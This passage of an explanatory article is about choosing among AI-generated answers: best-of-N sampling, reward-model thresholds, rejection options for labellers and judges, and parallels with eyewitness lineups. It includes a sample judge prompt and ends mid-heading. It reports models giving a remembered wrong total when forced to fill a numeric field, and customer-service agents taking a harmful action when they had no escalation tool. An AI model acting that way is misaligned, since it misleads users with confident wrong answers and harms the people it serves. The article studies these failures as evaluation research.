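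Extra candidates for an easy question include right answers, which usually win, but extra candidates for a hard question are almost all wrong. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, make the argument by holding the number of acceptable answers in a set fixed and adding unacceptable ones. Each added answer either loses, replaces another unacceptable winner or beats an acceptable one, so only a new acceptable answer can turn a false acceptance into a correct choice. If 1% of a model's answers to a question are right, 32 attempts have only a 28% chance of including a right one. If each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing (f = 0.05), the same 32 attempts have about an 80% chance of including a wrong one that passes.

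Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, examined whether answers that pass an automatic check are wrong more often on harder mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed, then asked human experts to re-mark a sample of the passing answers. The experts rejected 28% when the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also re-marked the answers, but much more leniently. The stricter one found 24% wrong in the hardest group, about half the experts' figure, so a second model is a poor way to estimate f.

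### A ceiling that no budget removes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew attention to this problem in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones through repeated attempts. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They accepted the programs that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of those were correct. Drawing more samples produces more programs that pass, but for any one task it doesn't change the share of them that are correct. For several weaker models, that share, averaged over tasks, was so low that even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

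They also calculated the best number of attempts if a correct program earned 1 point, a faulty one lost several points and returning nothing earned 0. They did not count computing time. When a faulty program lost 4 points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined. With that penalty, an accepted program is worth returning only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. Easy tasks yield a passing program within a few attempts, and programs accepted for the remaining tasks fall below that 80% threshold. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

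These models are now old, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why false acceptances rose much more slowly in some model families than in others. They also studied only programming and assumed that the tests never reject a correct program. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to current models too whenever the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. It does not apply to a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs.

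Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let p be the chance that one answer is right, g the chance that the check accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. One attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = gp, and accepted at all with probability s = gp + f(1 − p). If the system draws N independent answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random, the chance that it returns a right answer is

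S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. Here are two invented questions with g = 0.9 and f = 0.05.

| Attempts | Hard question (p = 1%): right / wrong / nothing | Easier question (p = 20%): right / wrong / nothing |
|---|---|---|
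| 1 | 1% / 5% / 94% | 18% / 4% / 78% |
| 4 | 3% / 18% / 79% | 52% / 11% / 37% |
| 32 | 13% / 72% / 15% | 82% / 18% / 0% |

With extra attempts, the system returns answers in cases where it would otherwise have returned nothing. For a given question, a fixed share of these answers is right, and that share is the ceiling on how often the system can return a right answer. The share is 82% on the easier question, just above the 80% needed to make an answer worth returning when a mistake loses 4 points. On the hard question it is 15%, even though the check is equally accurate on both. Measuring only how often the system returned a right answer would show both questions improving steadily up to 32 attempts, but would miss that it returned a wrong answer in 72% of the hard sets.

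Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one, so its maximum accuracy depends on how often the highest scores belong to right answers. Iyengar shows that this can raise or lower accuracy. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, choosing by the highest combined score from many judges and reward models was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the same method was right about 43% of the time, less often than using a single judge's verdict.

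Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that how well best-of-N, or drawing answers until one passes, works with a lot of computing generally can't be predicted from how well it works with a little. A test with a few candidates therefore won't settle which method is better with many, and an auditor has to test a reward model at the value of N that the product will use.

### Letting labellers reject every answer

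Some datasets have collected data for a better standard but not used it. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could choose among six grades of preference or mark "Neither response is valid", which the instructions reserved for pairs so bad that naming a winner was pointless. The dataset coded this label as −100 and excluded it from the preference scores. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), drops a pair if even one annotator used the label. Excluding these pairs makes sense for training on comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent "neither", but it removes the examples that most resemble a lineup without the culprit.

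Rho and Lee treat the rejection as something to learn from. A labeller sees a prompt with several answers and may pick one or reject them all. Borrowing a model that economists use for consumers who may buy nothing, they call rejection the outside option and give it a value of its own, C(q), which can vary with the prompt. A factual question might demand a better answer than a request for a poem. They then subtract C(q) from every answer's score, which fixes rejection at zero. The labeller's choices have these probabilities:

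P(picks answer i) = e^Rᵢ / (1 + Σ e^Rⱼ)

P(rejects all) = 1 / (1 + Σ e^Rⱼ)

The sum runs over all the answers shown, and the 1 stands for the outside option, since e⁰ = 1.

When two answers score 1 and −1, a labeller picks the better one 67% of the time, picks the worse one 9% of the time and rejects both 24% of the time. Subtracting one point from each score changes these figures to 47%, 6% and 47%. The better answer is still 7.4 times as likely to win as the worse one, so ordinary comparison data could not distinguish the two cases, but the rejection rate can. With rejection as an option, a positive score means that a labeller would accept the answer more often than reject it, and a negative score means the opposite.

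The formula also implies that labellers face the same problem as witnesses. Suppose six poor answers each score −1. A labeller who saw one of them alone would reject it 73% of the time, but one who saw all six would reject the whole set only 31% of the time, because each answer is another chance for a random error in its favour. Training allows for this if labellers' errors follow the assumed pattern. If they are also reluctant to reject, as Wells's witnesses seemed to be, the learned zero will set too low a standard. The instructions could make this worse. *HelpSteer2-Preference* withheld a "both equally good" option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, and an annotator used to picking a winner in every close pair may be slow to use "neither".

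A developer who sees few rejections in the data may want to balance the classes, a routine step in training classifiers. Rho and Lee warn against this because it moves the zero. Suppose labellers reject 10% of pairs and pick each answer 45% of the time, and the developer resamples until each outcome makes up a third of the data. By their formula, every score shifts by ln(0.333/0.45) − ln(0.333/0.10), or about −1.5. An answer that should score +1 now scores −0.5 and fails. Discarding rejections raises scores instead, and discarding all of them, as in the HelpSteer datasets, makes the zero impossible to estimate.

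### A threshold that rises with N

Even a perfectly placed zero would not be a safe threshold for best-of-N, because the reward model only estimates each score, and the highest of many estimates tends to be one that is too high. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as N grows.

They first look for prompts that the generator can hardly ever answer acceptably. For each of 500 prompts they generate 150 responses and count how many score above zero. A statistical test then labels the prompt as hard if the count is too low to be consistent with a 5% success rate, which in practice means at most one response in 150. They pool the scores from all the hard prompts, and F(r) is the share of these scores at or below r. For N candidates, they choose the threshold τ so that

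F(τ)^N = F(0).

The left side is the chance that all N scores from a hard prompt stay at or below τ, if the scores are independent. The right side is the chance that a single score stays at or below zero. Setting them equal makes the chance that at least one of N answers scores above τ the same as the chance that a single answer scores above zero.

Suppose F(0) = 0.95, so that 5% of single answers to hard prompts pass a threshold of zero. At that threshold, 81% of sets of 32 answers would contain at least one that passed. To lower that figure to 5%, F(τ) must be 0.95^(1/32), or 0.9984, which puts the threshold at about the 99.84th percentile of the scores. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.260 for 4 candidates to 0.599 for 16 and 0.748 for 32.

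A developer needs many thousands of scores from hard prompts to place such a threshold reliably, because only one or two in 1,000 lie above the 99.84th percentile. The actual experiment required a higher percentile than the example. If at most one response in 150 to a hard prompt scores above zero, F(0) is at least 0.993, and the threshold for 32 candidates lies above 99.97% of the scores.

The method is named for generating candidates in rounds. With two rounds of 16, the system compares the best of the first 16 with the threshold for 16 and stops if it passes. Otherwise it generates 16 more, compares the best of all 32 with the threshold for 32, and returns nothing if that fails too. This saves time on easy prompts but gives the system two chances to accept a wrong answer. In the example with F(0) = 0.95, the chance of accepting an answer to a hard prompt over both rounds is about 7.4%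 instead of 5%.

A more serious weakness is that the reward model's own scores determine which prompts count as hard. If the generator always makes the same mistake on a question and the reward model always misses it, most of the 150 responses score above zero, so the procedure counts the prompt as easy and leaves its scores out of F. The threshold then doesn't reflect the errors that matter most. An auditor with an answer key can avoid this by computing F from answers known to be wrong, such as those left after a removal test takes out the correct one.

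Iyengar's results on a very different task, repairing faults in real software, support raising the threshold as the number of candidates grows. A model checked each proposed repair and gave a probability that it was right. With a single attempt, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some good repairs and had no others to accept. The best policy was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. This pattern appeared even though the analysis counted returning nothing as a failure, and so gave no credit for withholding a bad repair.

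### What the guardrail gained and what it cost

Rho and Lee tested their method by giving a generator the opening words of film reviews to continue in a positive tone. A response was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it more positive than negative. With the threshold at zero, the number of unacceptable winners that the reward model accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. The average quality of the winners improved over the same range, so a developer watching only the average would have missed this increase. The rising threshold, with two rounds of 16, cut the 210 false acceptances to 63, while mean reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

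The full counts show a larger cost. (Rho and Lee report 1,000 test prompts, but the counts in each column add up to 2,000.)

| Highest-scoring response | 32 candidates, threshold at zero | Two rounds of 16, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, and accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Acceptable, but rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable, but accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Unacceptable, and rejected | 177 | 336 |

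The guardrail prevented 147 false acceptances but also rejected 486 acceptable responses, about 3.3 for each bad one it stopped. By Stroebl and colleagues' accounting, it is worth using only if the harm from a bad response is more than 3.3 times the benefit of a good one. That may well be true for medical advice but seems unlikely for film reviews.

We can also use the table to check, as in the previous section, whether the change improves discrimination or only makes the chooser more reluctant. If accepting an acceptable winner is a hit and accepting an unacceptable one is a false alarm, the higher threshold lowers the hit rate from 95.4% to 65.7% and the false-alarm rate from 54.1% to 15.8%. The criterion c moves from −0.89 to +0.30, while d' goes from 1.58 to 1.41. The system became much more conservative but no better at telling good responses from bad, as one would expect when the same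 reward model produced the scores in both cases. Gronlund and colleagues found the same trade-off in most lineup reforms.

Rho and Lee's headline comparison understates the benefit of the learned zero, because their baseline already counts a winner below zero as rejected. Ordinary best-of-N, which has no threshold, would have returned all 387 unacceptable winners in the middle column. Training on rejections caught 177 of them and lost only 74 acceptable responses, a far better trade-off than raising the threshold.

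It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real judging. The generator had only 270 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the task was to sound positive, which is much easier to recognise than a correct proof. The labellers were simulated by taking the classifier's scores, adding random errors of exactly the type the reward model assumes, and recording the highest result. The errors were so large that when two responses both had the worst possible score, a simulated labeller would still have picked one of them 42% of the time. It is encouraging that such noisy choices produced a usable zero. But the experiment can't show whether human rejections follow the formula, and it didn't test a standard that varies with the prompt, because the simulation gave the outside option the same value for every prompt.

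### When the prompts or the generator change

A reward of zero has no meaning with ordinary comparison data, but with rejections it marks the point at which these labellers would accept an answer to this prompt half the time. This is a standard of acceptability, and it matches correctness only as well as the labellers can judge correctness. If they can't follow a proof, they will accept one that looks convincing, and the reward model will learn to score convincing-looking proofs above zero.

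A prompt-specific zero has an advantage over a single global cut-off because the rule "accept above zero" can be strict for a dosage question and loose for a limerick. The rising threshold gives up part of this advantage because it takes a value such as 0.748 from a pool of hard prompts and applies it to every prompt. This assumes that scoring 0.748 above the standard is equally good evidence of an acceptable answer on all prompts. The zero itself is also less reliable on new kinds of prompt, because it has to be estimated for questions whose answers labellers never judged.

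*WildReward* tries to make scores comparable across prompts by learning ordered grades of satisfaction from real conversations with users. Its test measures how often a good answer to one prompt outscores a bad answer to another, which is closer to what a threshold requires than the usual pairwise test. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how much of a score comes from the prompt alone. It scores one generic reply under many prompts, scores each response under prompts it was not written for, and rewords each prompt three times. If the generic reply scores far higher under some prompts than under others, the developer should suspect that the zero point shifts from prompt to prompt. But the same reply may be adequate for one prompt and useless for another, so someone has to read the extreme cases to tell whether the difference is an error.

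A fixed threshold can also let through more wrong answers when the generator changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers on MATH-500 from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models tested, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are better written and closer to being right. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, no more than expected by chance. The larger model's right and wrong answers both scored higher in general, and a new threshold could allow for that.

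Fixed tests have no threshold to reset. On HumanEval, 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the ordinary tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often faulty. Both findings can hold because the first measures the share of wrong programs that pass, and the second measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 5%. The strong model writes so few wrong programs that they make up only about 3% of what passes, compared with about 22% for the weak model.

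Upgrading the generator can reduce the number of wrong answers that reach users while making the reward model worse at rejecting a set in which every answer is wrong. Overall accuracy will show only the improvement. Before releasing a new generator, the developer should collect graded answers from it, recompute the thresholds for the number of candidates in use, and repeat the removal test on sets made entirely of the new generator's mistakes.

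## Telling the judge that every candidate may be wrong

A reward model needs new training data or graded answers before it can reject a whole set, but a prompted judge may need only a better prompt. Similarly, an officer can ask a witness to find the culprit in the lineup, or can add that the culprit may or may not be there. Psychologists have studied that warning since 1981. The warning reliably makes witnesses pick fewer innocent people, but it is much less certain that it helps them tell the innocent from the guilty.

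### What the warning does to witnesses

Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine ran the first experiment. They staged an act of vandalism and later showed 100 witnesses a live lineup. As Wells and colleagues describe it, some witnesses heard instructions implying that the vandal was in the lineup, and their form had no "none of the above" option. The others heard that he might be absent, and their form included that option. When he was absent, 78% of the first group picked an innocent person, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, 87% of the warned witnesses still identified him.

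If the witnesses were divided evenly, each condition had only about 25 people, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 points, rather than the 45 observed. Malpass and Devine also changed the spoken warning and the form together. Someone building a judge can change them separately, since the warning would be a sentence in the prompt and the form would be part of the output format.

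In 1997 the psychologist Nancy Steblay combined the existing experiments on warning witnesses that the culprit may not be in the lineup. According to Wells and colleagues, she found that the warning reduced picks when the culprit was absent and did not affect how often witnesses identified him when he was present. Steblay's 2013 analysis covers 16 experiments with 3,200 witnesses, and the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives its averages. Clark's *Blackstone and the Balance of Eyewitness Identification Evidence* averages 19 comparisons and disputes the claim that the warning doesn't reduce correct identifications.

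| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Steblay, culprit absent** | | |
| Picks anyone | 70% | 43% |
| Picks the innocent suspect | 40% | 19% |
| **Steblay, culprit present** | | |
| Picks the culprit | 59% | 54% |
| Picks a filler | 26% | 15% |
| **Clark** | | |
| Picks the innocent suspect | 15% | 9% |
| Picks the culprit | 60% | 53% |

Both reviews found that the warning reduces correct identifications by five or six percentage points, but they disagree about how many innocent suspects it protects. If there are as many innocent suspects as guilty ones, the warning protects about four innocent suspects for each culprit missed by Steblay's averages, and about one by Clark's. The averages for innocent suspects are so far apart that the two reviews must have used different experiments or counted identifications of innocent suspects differently.

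Even a one-for-one exchange is good by the standard in Clark's title, the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Clark therefore calls the recommendation to warn witnesses uncontroversial, but insists that it has a downside.

### A stricter witness or a better one?

Clark et al. (2015) report that the warning lowers correct and false identifications together and leaves d' unchanged, which means it changes only the criterion. The averages in the table fit that account only roughly. If any pick counts as a detection, d' calculated from Steblay's averages is 0.51 without the warning and 0.67 with it, while c moves from −0.78 to −0.16. If only picks of the suspect count, d' rises from 0.48 to 0.98. The rise in Clark's averages is smaller, from 1.28 to 1.43. A d' calculated from averaged rates can differ from the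 average d' of the experiments, so these figures can't settle whether the warning improves discrimination, but they do show a clear move towards caution.

The dispute lasted partly because researchers used a measure that rewards caution, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. On Clark's averages, the warning raises this ratio from 3.9 to 6.0. But if d' had stayed at 1.28 and witnesses had only become strict enough to bring false identifications down to 9%, they would have identified the culprit 47% of the time and the ratio would still have risen to 5.3. Clark et al. point out that the ratio keeps rising as witnesses get closer to picking nobody. An auditor who reports only how often a judge's picks are right can make the same mistake, because a judge that picks less often will usually look better.

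The warning may be more useful to a language-model judge than to the police, because every wrong pick matters for the judge, not only picks of an innocent suspect. Based on Steblay's averages, warning the witnesses of 100 target-present and 100 target-absent lineups would prevent 38 wrong picks of any kind and lose 5 correct ones. But 43% of warned witnesses still picked someone when the culprit was absent.

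### Giving the witness something to point to

Children reject target-absent lineups less often than adults do. Researchers have therefore tried adding a "wildcard", a picture that stands for "not here", often a silhouette with a question mark. A child can then point at something without having to tell an adult that the task has no answer.

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose a large red X if the right answer was missing from a lineup. The 1,055 participants, aged five and up, wore a virtual reality headset and watched two men steal a woman's bags in a park. Before seeing any suspects, they practised on two lineups. One contained a car among other vehicles. In the other, they were asked to find an apple that was not there. If they picked another food, an assistant told them that the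 X was the right choice and had them try again.

The participants therefore knew what the X meant, and they had also heard that the thief might be absent. When he was absent, between 47% and 59% of each group still picked an innocent person. The children aged five to eight who had seen the thieves for only six seconds chose the X for 41% of lineups both with and without the thief, so their use of it gave no information about whether he was there.

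Moore and colleagues gave every participant the X, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. They also made the crime hard to remember, and even adults who saw the thieves for longer identified them only 24% of the time. But the youngest group is a useful warning against assuming that adding "none" to a judge's prompt has worked just because the judge uses it.

### Warning a model without giving it a way out

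Malpass and Devine gave witnesses both a warning and a reject option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models only the warning. They gave the models simple addition problems with two wrong answers, A and B, and told them to respond only with one of those letters. One version of the prompt added that the right answer might not be among the options, a second added nothing, and a third told the model to choose one even if both were wrong. A model succeeded if it broke the required format by objecting or giving the correct sum.

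| Model | Warned | No guidance | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 43% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 58% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |

All five models could do the sums, choosing correctly at least 93% of the time when one option was right and the other wrong. A one-sentence warning that both options might be wrong greatly increased how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected. The warning barely helped GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini did worse with it. Llama 3.1 405B objected more often when told to choose anyway than when told nothing, perhaps because the instruction implied that both options might be wrong.

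GPT-4o's failure is surprising because, in Song and colleagues' word problems, it picked "Something else" 98% of the time when the right number was missing. The tasks differ, but both are easy arithmetic. GPT-4o seems to have been able to reject all the proposed answers when the list included an option for doing so, but to have followed the format and picked one of them when it didn't.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the wrong numbers with unrelated nouns, so the options for a sum were words like "chair" or "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, while Llama 3.1 405B and a small mathematics model, Qwen2-Math-7B, always refused. The models that picked a noun were more likely following the format than mistaking the noun for a possible answer. Four models, including GPT-4o mini, did better when the researchers dropped the instruction to give only a letter, and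 better still when the models could reason step by step.

These models are two years old, so we can infer little about current models from their exact scores. Góral and colleagues also report only one accuracy per model for questions that had a right option, not one for each wording, so we can't tell whether the warning made models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet reject right answers too.

### When the answer field is mandatory

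The problem with formats persists in newer models. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) studied what happens when a model remembers a wrong conclusion but has lost the information behind it. In a typical case, a model had added up a shopping bill using a wrong subtotal. A new session began with a note that included the wrong total but not the prices. The user then said which subtotal was wrong and asked the model to recalculate. Without the prices, the model should have said that it could not.

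Kwon asked for the answer in three ways: as free text, in a field that accepted either a number or the word "INSUFFICIENT", and in a field that accepted only a number. Each figure below comes from 96 trials.

| Model | Wrong answer in free text | Wrong answer when "INSUFFICIENT" was allowed | Remembered wrong total when a number was required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
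| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 48% | 49% |

The first four models never gave a wrong total in free text. When the field was mandatory, they gave the wrong total from the note in most or all of the cases where they had otherwise refused. Kwon repeated the test with a note that contained no total. The forced answers never matched the earlier wrong total, so the models had been copying it from the note, not guessing it. Claude Sonnet left half the mandatory fields unanswered when the note had no total, but it always filled them in when the note contained a wrong one.

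These trials tested memory, so applying them to judging is an inference. But a judge that must return a candidate's number, as the proof-selection prompt requires, is in a similar position, because it has several wrong answers it could copy. Even if the prompt carefully warned that every candidate may be wrong, the judge would have no permitted way to reject them all.

Kwon found the same pattern in a test of tool-calling customer-service agents. When they had a tool for handing a doubtful case to someone else, the four leading models took the harmful action at most 7% of the time. Without that tool, three of them took the harmful action, and only Claude Opus 4.8 still refused.

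An explicit way to decline doesn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B gave more wrong answers with the "INSUFFICIENT" field than in free text, because in free text it had often hedged without committing to a number. Developers have to test the format with the judge they use.

### Preferring one blank page to another

Many pairwise judges can declare a tie instead of picking a winner. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges use this option by giving them pairs of empty or identical answers. They define a judge's dark current as the share of these trials in which it prefers one answer even though the prompt allows a tie. The term comes from light sensors, which produce a small current, called dark current, even in complete darkness.

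Llama 3.1 8B preferred one of the two in 80 of 120 trials, a dark current of 0.667. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, had a dark current of 0, though with 120 trials their true rates could still be as high as about 3%.

Judges that did well on blank answers did not always do well on real ones. Usami and colleagues also wrote pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so that a tie was correct. Qwen2.5-14B preferred one of the answers 99% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 26% of the time. To create pairs of unequal quality, they wrote a series of answers for each of ten tasks, each meeting one more requirement than the last, up to five. The answers in a one-step pair differ by one requirement, and those in a five-step pair differ by all five.

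They then made the prompt stricter for Qwen2.5-32B. The original said the two answers might be equally good and allowed a tie. The new one told the judge to declare a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, length or other surface features.

| | Original prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal answers: prefers one | 25.8% | 0% |
| One-step difference: picks the better | 94% | 50% |
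| One-step difference: declares a tie | 6% | 50% |
| One-step difference: picks the worse | 0% | 0% |
| Five-step difference: picks the better | 100% | 100% |

The strict prompt removed every false preference, but the judge now missed half the one-step differences. It was applying the instruction too widely, since a missing requirement is not a surface feature. Testing only five-step pairs would not have revealed this problem, and neither would measuring accuracy among the pairs with a declared winner, which was 100% under both prompts.

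Usami and colleagues conclude that prompting shifts the judge's criterion without improving its ability to tell answers apart. A rough calculation supports this. If a preference in a one-step pair counts as a hit and a preference between equal answers counts as a false alarm, d' is about 2.20 and c about −0.45 under the original prompt. A judge with the same d' that detected only half the one-step differences would prefer one of two equal answers about 1.4% of the time, or in fewer than two of the 120 trials on average. Finding no such preferences is therefore unsurprising, and a change of criterion is enough to explain the result, though there are too few trials to rule out a modest change in d' in either direction.

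If a false preference and a missed one-step difference are equally bad, the strict prompt is better only when more than about 63% of pairs are truly equal.

The general claim about prompting goes further than the evidence. It rests on one model and two prompts, with only 20 trials on five-step differences. The answers came from an artificial checklist, and Usami and colleagues did not measure dark current again under the strict prompt. Another kind of instruction, such as telling the judge to work out the answer first, might well improve discrimination.

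### An instruction that separates "tie" from "none"

A tie is a poor substitute for a reject option because two hopeless answers can be equally good. If the judge declares a tie and the system then returns either answer at random, the user receives a wrong one, although the judge made no mistake. The judge needs separate responses for "these are equally acceptable" and "none of these is acceptable". Here is an instruction that provides both:

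> You will see a question and several candidate answers. Any number of them may be acceptable, including none.
>
> An answer is acceptable only if its conclusion is correct and its reasoning contains no error that affects the conclusion. Being better than the other candidates does not make an answer acceptable.
>
> First list the acceptable candidates. Then give one outcome:
>
> PICK: only one candidate is acceptable, or one acceptable candidate is better than the others in a way that matters to the user.
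>
> TIE: two or more acceptable candidates are best, and they do not differ in a way that matters to the user.
>
> NONE: no candidate is acceptable. Do not name the closest one.
>
> UNSURE: you cannot tell whether any candidate is acceptable.
>
> Ignore differences in style and length unless they affect correctness.

The output has three fields, and only these combinations are valid:

| Outcome | Acceptable candidates | Choice |
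|---|---|---|
| PICK | One or more numbers | One number from that list |
| TIE | Two or more numbers | Empty |
| NONE | An empty list | Empty |
| UNSURE | Empty | Empty |

The list comes first because a model writes its output in order, so it must apply the standard before it names a winner. For essays or advice, the developer would need to replace the second paragraph with a standard that suits the task. The wording "may be acceptable, including none" is deliberately neutral, because telling the judge that most sets contain no good answer would push it towards rejection whether or not that was true.

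No published experiment has tested this wording, and the software around the judge can undo its effect. If a program treats an empty choice as an error and either prompts the judge again until it returns a number or defaults to the first candidate, the judge can't reject every candidate in practice.

### Checking that the judge is not just rejecting more

The removal test and the calculation of d' described earlier apply directly to a new prompt. Trying the prompt on a few pairs with known outcomes is an easy first check, and it also shows whether the judge distinguishes between its possible responses.

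| The two candidates | Right outcome | A common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two blank answers | NONE | PICK: the judge prefers one without any evidence |
| Two copies of a correct answer | TIE | NONE: the judge has become too strict |
| Two copies of a wrong answer | NONE | TIE: the judge treats equal as acceptable |
| A correct answer and a copy with one serious error | PICK | TIE: the judge misses the difference |

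The second row matters most because a judge that merely rejects more of everything will do well on the blank and wrong pairs but begin to fail on two copies of a correct answer. The copies should include correct answers that are awkwardly written or use an unusual method, since a stricter judge will probably reject those first. An easy test reveals little, as Usami and colleagues' five-step pairs show.

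A developer can also check whether the old prompt would have done as well with a stricter rule for accepting its choices. Clark et al. describe warned and unwarned witnesses as two points on the same ROC curve, a graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion varies. To draw such a curve for a judge, the developer can run the old prompt ten times on each set and accept a candidate only if enough runs agree on it. Requiring six runs, then eight, then ten gives three points. Suppose that with eight runs required, the old prompt accepts a candidate from 75% of target-present sets and 25% of target-absent ones, while the new prompt accepts one from 74% and 24%. The new prompt has then made the judge more cautious but no better at telling the sets apart. It may still be worth having, because it needs one run instead of ten.

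A model can seem strict merely because it tends to answer "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, and most said "yes" too rarely. It then reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" favoured using it. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for answering "no" explained nearly all the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after accounting for this preference.

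For a judge, the corresponding questions are "Is at least one candidate acceptable?" and, in a separate run, "Are all the candidates unacceptable?" The two answers should always be opposite. A judge that often answers "no" to both is biased toward that word, so its answers to the first question make it look stricter than it is. If it often answers "yes" to both, the first question makes it look too lenient.

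## Showing the candidates together or one at a time

A witness who has heard the warning still sees six faces side by side and can easily pick the closest match. In 1985 the psychologists Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells proposed showing the faces one at a time to prevent this comparison. After decades of argument, the evidence suggests that this makes many witnesses more cautious but does little to improve their ability to recognise the culprit. For language models, comparing answers often reveals differences that are missed when each answer is scored separately, but it cannot show whether the best answer is good enough.

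### The sequential lineup

Lindsay and Wells staged a theft in front of 243 students. Some then saw six photographs together. The others saw them one at a time and had to say yes or no to each before seeing the next. In each format, some lineups included the thief and others had an innocent suspect in his place.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Thief present: picks him | 58% | 50% |
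| Thief absent: picks the innocent suspect | 43% | 17% |

Lindsay and Wells reasoned that a witness who can't see all the faces together has to compare each one with memory, which is absolute judgment. Their results fit this well. If picks of the guilty suspect count as hits and picks of the innocent suspect as false alarms, d' rises from 0.38 in simultaneous lineups to 0.95 in sequential ones, so the sequential witnesses seem to have been more accurate as well as more cautious. But an innocent suspect who looked no more like the thief than the fillers did would have been picked by at most a sixth of the witnesses (17%). This one was picked by 43%, so he must have resembled the thief closely, and a fairer lineup would have left less room for improvement.

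Two meta-analyses led by Nancy Steblay, in 2001 and 2011, also favoured sequential lineups. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 30% of US police jurisdictions adopted some version, as did Canada and the United Kingdom. But many of the early studies measured performance by the ratio of correct to false identifications, which rewards caution. Critics objected that researchers had dismissed the loss of correct identifications in sequential lineups as too small to matter.

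### ROC curves and their critics

In 2012 Laura Mickes, Heather Flowe and John Wixted compared simultaneous and sequential lineups using ROC curves, which separate accuracy from caution. They drew the curves from witnesses' stated confidence. Counting only the most confident identifications gives a strict point on the curve, and including less confident ones gives more lenient points. One of their experiments favoured simultaneous lineups and two did not. Later studies by other groups also found either a simultaneous advantage or no clear difference, which seriously challenged the claim that sequential lineups are superior.

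The main objection to these curves, which Yang and colleagues describe, is that they usually plot only identifications of the suspect and leave out filler picks and rejections. This matters more for a language-model judge than for a witness, because any wrong pick the judge makes may reach a user.

Kaesler and colleagues raise a different problem, that the format changes the curve even when memory is the same. In a calculation with their equations, the culprit's average match to memory is 1.85 standard deviations above that of an innocent face, and the witness's criterion for accepting a face is 1.2. If the faces appear together, the witness picks the best match above that criterion, but if they appear one at a time, the witness picks the first face above it and the procedure stops.

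| | Together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: picks him | 65% | 56% |
| Culprit present: picks a filler | 21% | 30% |
| Culprit present: picks nobody | 14% | 14% |
| Culprit absent: picks somebody | 52% | 52% |
| Culprit absent: picks nobody | 48% | 48% |

The sequential witness identifies the culprit less often only because a filler sometimes passes the criterion of 1.2 before the culprit appears. When the culprit is absent, the two witnesses pick someone equally often, because each picks someone whenever at least one face exceeds 1.2. Showing faces one at a time therefore doesn't protect innocent people unless it also makes the witness stricter.

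The same arithmetic applies to a program that checks answers in turn and returns the first acceptable one. This may save computing time, but the program will sometimes return a mediocre answer when a better one comes later. Scoring every answer separately and returning the highest-scoring one above the threshold avoids this loss.

### More cautious, but no more accurate

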